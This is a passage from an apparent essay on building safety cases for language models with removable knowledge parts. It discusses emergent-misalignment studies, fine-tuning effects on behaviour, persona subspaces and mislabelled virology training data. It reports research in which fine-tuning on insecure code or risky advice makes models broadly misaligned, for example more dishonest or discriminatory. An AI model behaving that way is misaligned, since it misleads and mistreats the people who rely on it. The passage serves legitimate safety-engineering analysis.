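Size does not explain the differences. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same prompts with good answers, the shifts were close to zero, so the bad answers caused the change, not fine-tuning itself. Some of Ministral's result may reflect lost ability rather than misalignment. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

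The result for Qwen3.8-27B looks encouraging but may be due to the fine-tuning method. Domingues and colleagues trained small add-on weights, and in 48 of the model's 64 layers these did not modify the components that carry information between tokens. Fine-tuning more of the model might have had a larger effect.

Developers could accept that fine-tuning has wide effects and repeat their tests afterwards, but a short test can miss those effects. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most earlier studies used, yet it shifted discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

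Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical that the phenomenon is robust. They trained one model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. As few as 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and it did not return when they trained on the risky advice again. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With answers of similar length, they could make the model misaligned a second time. They did reproduce the original effect, though. Its sensitivity to answer length is a problem for a safety case, because engineers would be unlikely to list the average length of training answers in a module's interface.

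The effects may be wide because the model has something like a shared setting for the kind of character it is playing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) finds a small set of activity patterns that exists before fine-tuning. Adding them to the model's activity without fine-tuning it produced broad misalignment, and keeping them out during fine-tuning prevented it. Earlier researchers had found similar patterns in separately fine-tuned models, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) investigates whether such models also rely on the same attention heads.

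If this explanation is right, the shared patterns are a common cause in the engineers' sense, because one change to them can affect honesty, advice and attitudes to people at once. In a GRAM model, these patterns would probably be in the core, since the model would use them for every kind of text. This is a guess, because none of these experiments used a model with removable parts.

For the software company's model, the developer would have to treat fine-tuning the core as what Kelly calls an architectural change and re-examine every module about behaviour. The Virology Removal module might still hold, because code contains little virology. The small shifts in the CBRN column are not evidence for this, since they measure whether a model gives harmful answers, not how much it knows.

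### Adding a part or finding mislabelled data

Adding a part can be a much smaller change. Suppose the developer freezes the core and trains a LoRA adapter on chemistry beside it. For customers who don't get the adapter, the served weights are unchanged, so all the old evidence still applies. The developer needs a new safety case module for chemistry and a revised one for the serving software, because it now has another switch.

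Customers who get chemistry together with another subject need an interaction module too, because adapters combine less well than GRAM's own parts. GRAM's parts work together even though the model never trains with all of them on. In the story experiment, the method still worked with as many as 20 removable topics, although the model got slightly better at predicting removed topics as the number of topics grew. But each of those models came from a new training run. A developer who adds a part that way gets a new core, and the old evidence applies only to the previous model.

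The third change is a discovery about the training data. A year after release, an auditor finds that the classifier labelled 5% of the virology papers as general biology, and the core learned from all of those mislabelled papers. No weights have changed, but the evidence in item 6 of the interface is now wrong, and the claim in item 1 may be wrong too.

The interface helps by showing which claims relied on the classifier. The developer can rerun the fine-tuning test and may find that the model still does no better than a filtered one. But if the filtered model's data was filtered with the same labels, that model learned from the same papers, and the comparison will not reveal the problem. The developer would have to correct the labels and retrain at least the filtered model.

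The same classifier probably labelled the cybersecurity and nuclear physics data too, so those modules also need checking. If the core turns out to contain too much dangerous knowledge, switching modules off won't remove it. The developer would have to retrain the core or use unlearning, which is less resistant to fine-tuning.

### How independent is sufficiently independent?

An optimist could reply that these requirements are stricter than those engineers apply in practice. ISO 26262 requires elements to be "sufficiently independent", which is a matter of judgment. Dependent failure analysis seldom produces a probability, and car engineers accept lighter memory protection at the lower ASILs. No carmaker has a mathematical proof covering all its software, so it seems unfair to demand one from an AI developer.

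On this view, evidence about a removable part can also be a matter of degree. Half a million tokens of fine-tuning is one stated level of testing. Developers could use more fine-tuning to test the removal of more dangerous subjects, and publish the amount at which the removed knowledge returns. They could also keep the core frozen after its last full round of testing, which would avoid emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning. The persona experiments suggest a way to make fine-tuning safer.

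Much of this is reasonable, especially when a part is absent. The developer can then compare the served model with a filtered one and repeat the comparison whenever something changes. The car and aviation standards don't require a single measure to be perfect if other measures back it up.

The argument is weaker for active parts. When engineers judge two elements sufficiently independent, they have a wiring diagram and a memory map that show most of the routes between the two. They may overlook a route, as Concorde's engineers did, but they have only a short list to check. An active part of a language model can affect everything after it through the residual stream, and researchers can't yet say which of those effects matter. A judgement that the part is sufficiently independent would rest almost entirely on tests of the behaviours someone thought to measure.

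How much evidence is needed also depends on the harm a leak could cause. If a removable part for a company's private code leaks, the company loses some secrets, and today's tests might be adequate. A leak of virology knowledge could contribute to many deaths. An engineer would class that hazard among the most severe, for which car and aviation standards require the strongest evidence of independence.
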